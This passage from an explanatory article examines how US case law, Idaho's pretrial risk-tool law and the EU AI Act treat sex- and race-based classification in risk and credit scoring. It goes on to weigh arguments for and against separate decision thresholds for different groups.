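The test for classification by sex is less strict, but a classification based on an accurate statistic may still fail it. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had shown that police arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drink-driving. The Court thought this too weak a basis for restricting all young men. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court nevertheless accepted a version of COMPAS that took sex into account,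 because doing so made the score more accurate. The defendant had raised due process, not equal protection, so the decision leaves open whether using sex in the score violates equal protection.

Idaho came closest to making equal error rates a legal requirement. House Bill 118, as introduced in 2019, would have required proof that a pretrial risk tool was free of bias, including balanced error rates between protected classes and other people. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill became law. The law opens the data and documents used to build and validate a tool to public inspection, lets defendants review the calculation of their own scores, and stops developers from using trade secrecy to withhold evidence in a criminal case. Outsiders may therefore be able to test a tool for equalised odds, but a tool that fails the test is still legal.

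### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", along with many tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has also banned tools that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

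Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. They must also document the system's accuracy, including for particular groups where relevant, and its potentially discriminatory impacts. Lenders must assess a credit-scoring system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it.

The Act does not name equalised odds or set a maximum gap in error rates. Developers have to choose a measure and justify it, so two lenders could reach opposite conclusions about similar systems by choosing different measures.

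The Act treats group data differently from Regulation B. Developers may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission does not make it lawful to set a different threshold for each ethnic group.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for credit and reoffending tools, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Lenders therefore need the amended timetable to work out their obligations.

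### Should decisions depend on group?

The strongest argument for using group membership is that it can make predictions more accurate, because the same facts can indicate different risks in different groups. In Broward County, for example, the same COMPAS score corresponded to different reoffending rates for women and men. Critics of equalised odds such as Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this argument.

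A second argument is that forbidding a system from using group membership directly can make it do so indirectly. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, tested training methods that narrow a gap between groups without seeing anyone's group at the time of the decision. In an artificial hiring example, such a method favoured applicants with long hair because hair length was a clue to sex, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women. Separate thresholds for men and women would have directed the adjustment to women and preserved the ranking within each sex.

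The main objection to separate thresholds is that a person should not lose a loan or go to jail because of race. A white applicant refused a loan with a score of 600 did nothing to cause the unequal error rates, and group averages do not answer that applicant's complaint. The objection is stronger where a score means the same thing in both groups, because the lender then refuses one of two people who are equally likely to repay. If the score underestimates how likely one group is to repay, separate thresholds may correct that error rather than give the group an advantage.

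Setting a separate threshold for each group also raises practical problems. A lender that cannot ask about race would have to guess it from each applicant's surname and address, and a wrong guess could lead the lender to refuse someone a loan. Thresholds set by race and sex do not account for age or disability, and each added characteristic leaves fewer people in each group from whom to estimate a threshold.

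Developers can avoid some of these problems by using group data only to build or choose the model, then applying the same formula and threshold to everyone. Hellman argues that using race to decide which other traits a model should contain need not count as disparate treatment. Scalia's reasoning supports the opposite view, since he thought that choosing a policy because of its racial results was itself a decision based on race. If a lender switches to an equally accurate model to help Black applicants who would repay, it treats identical applicants the same, but on Scalia's view its motive could make the switch unlawful.
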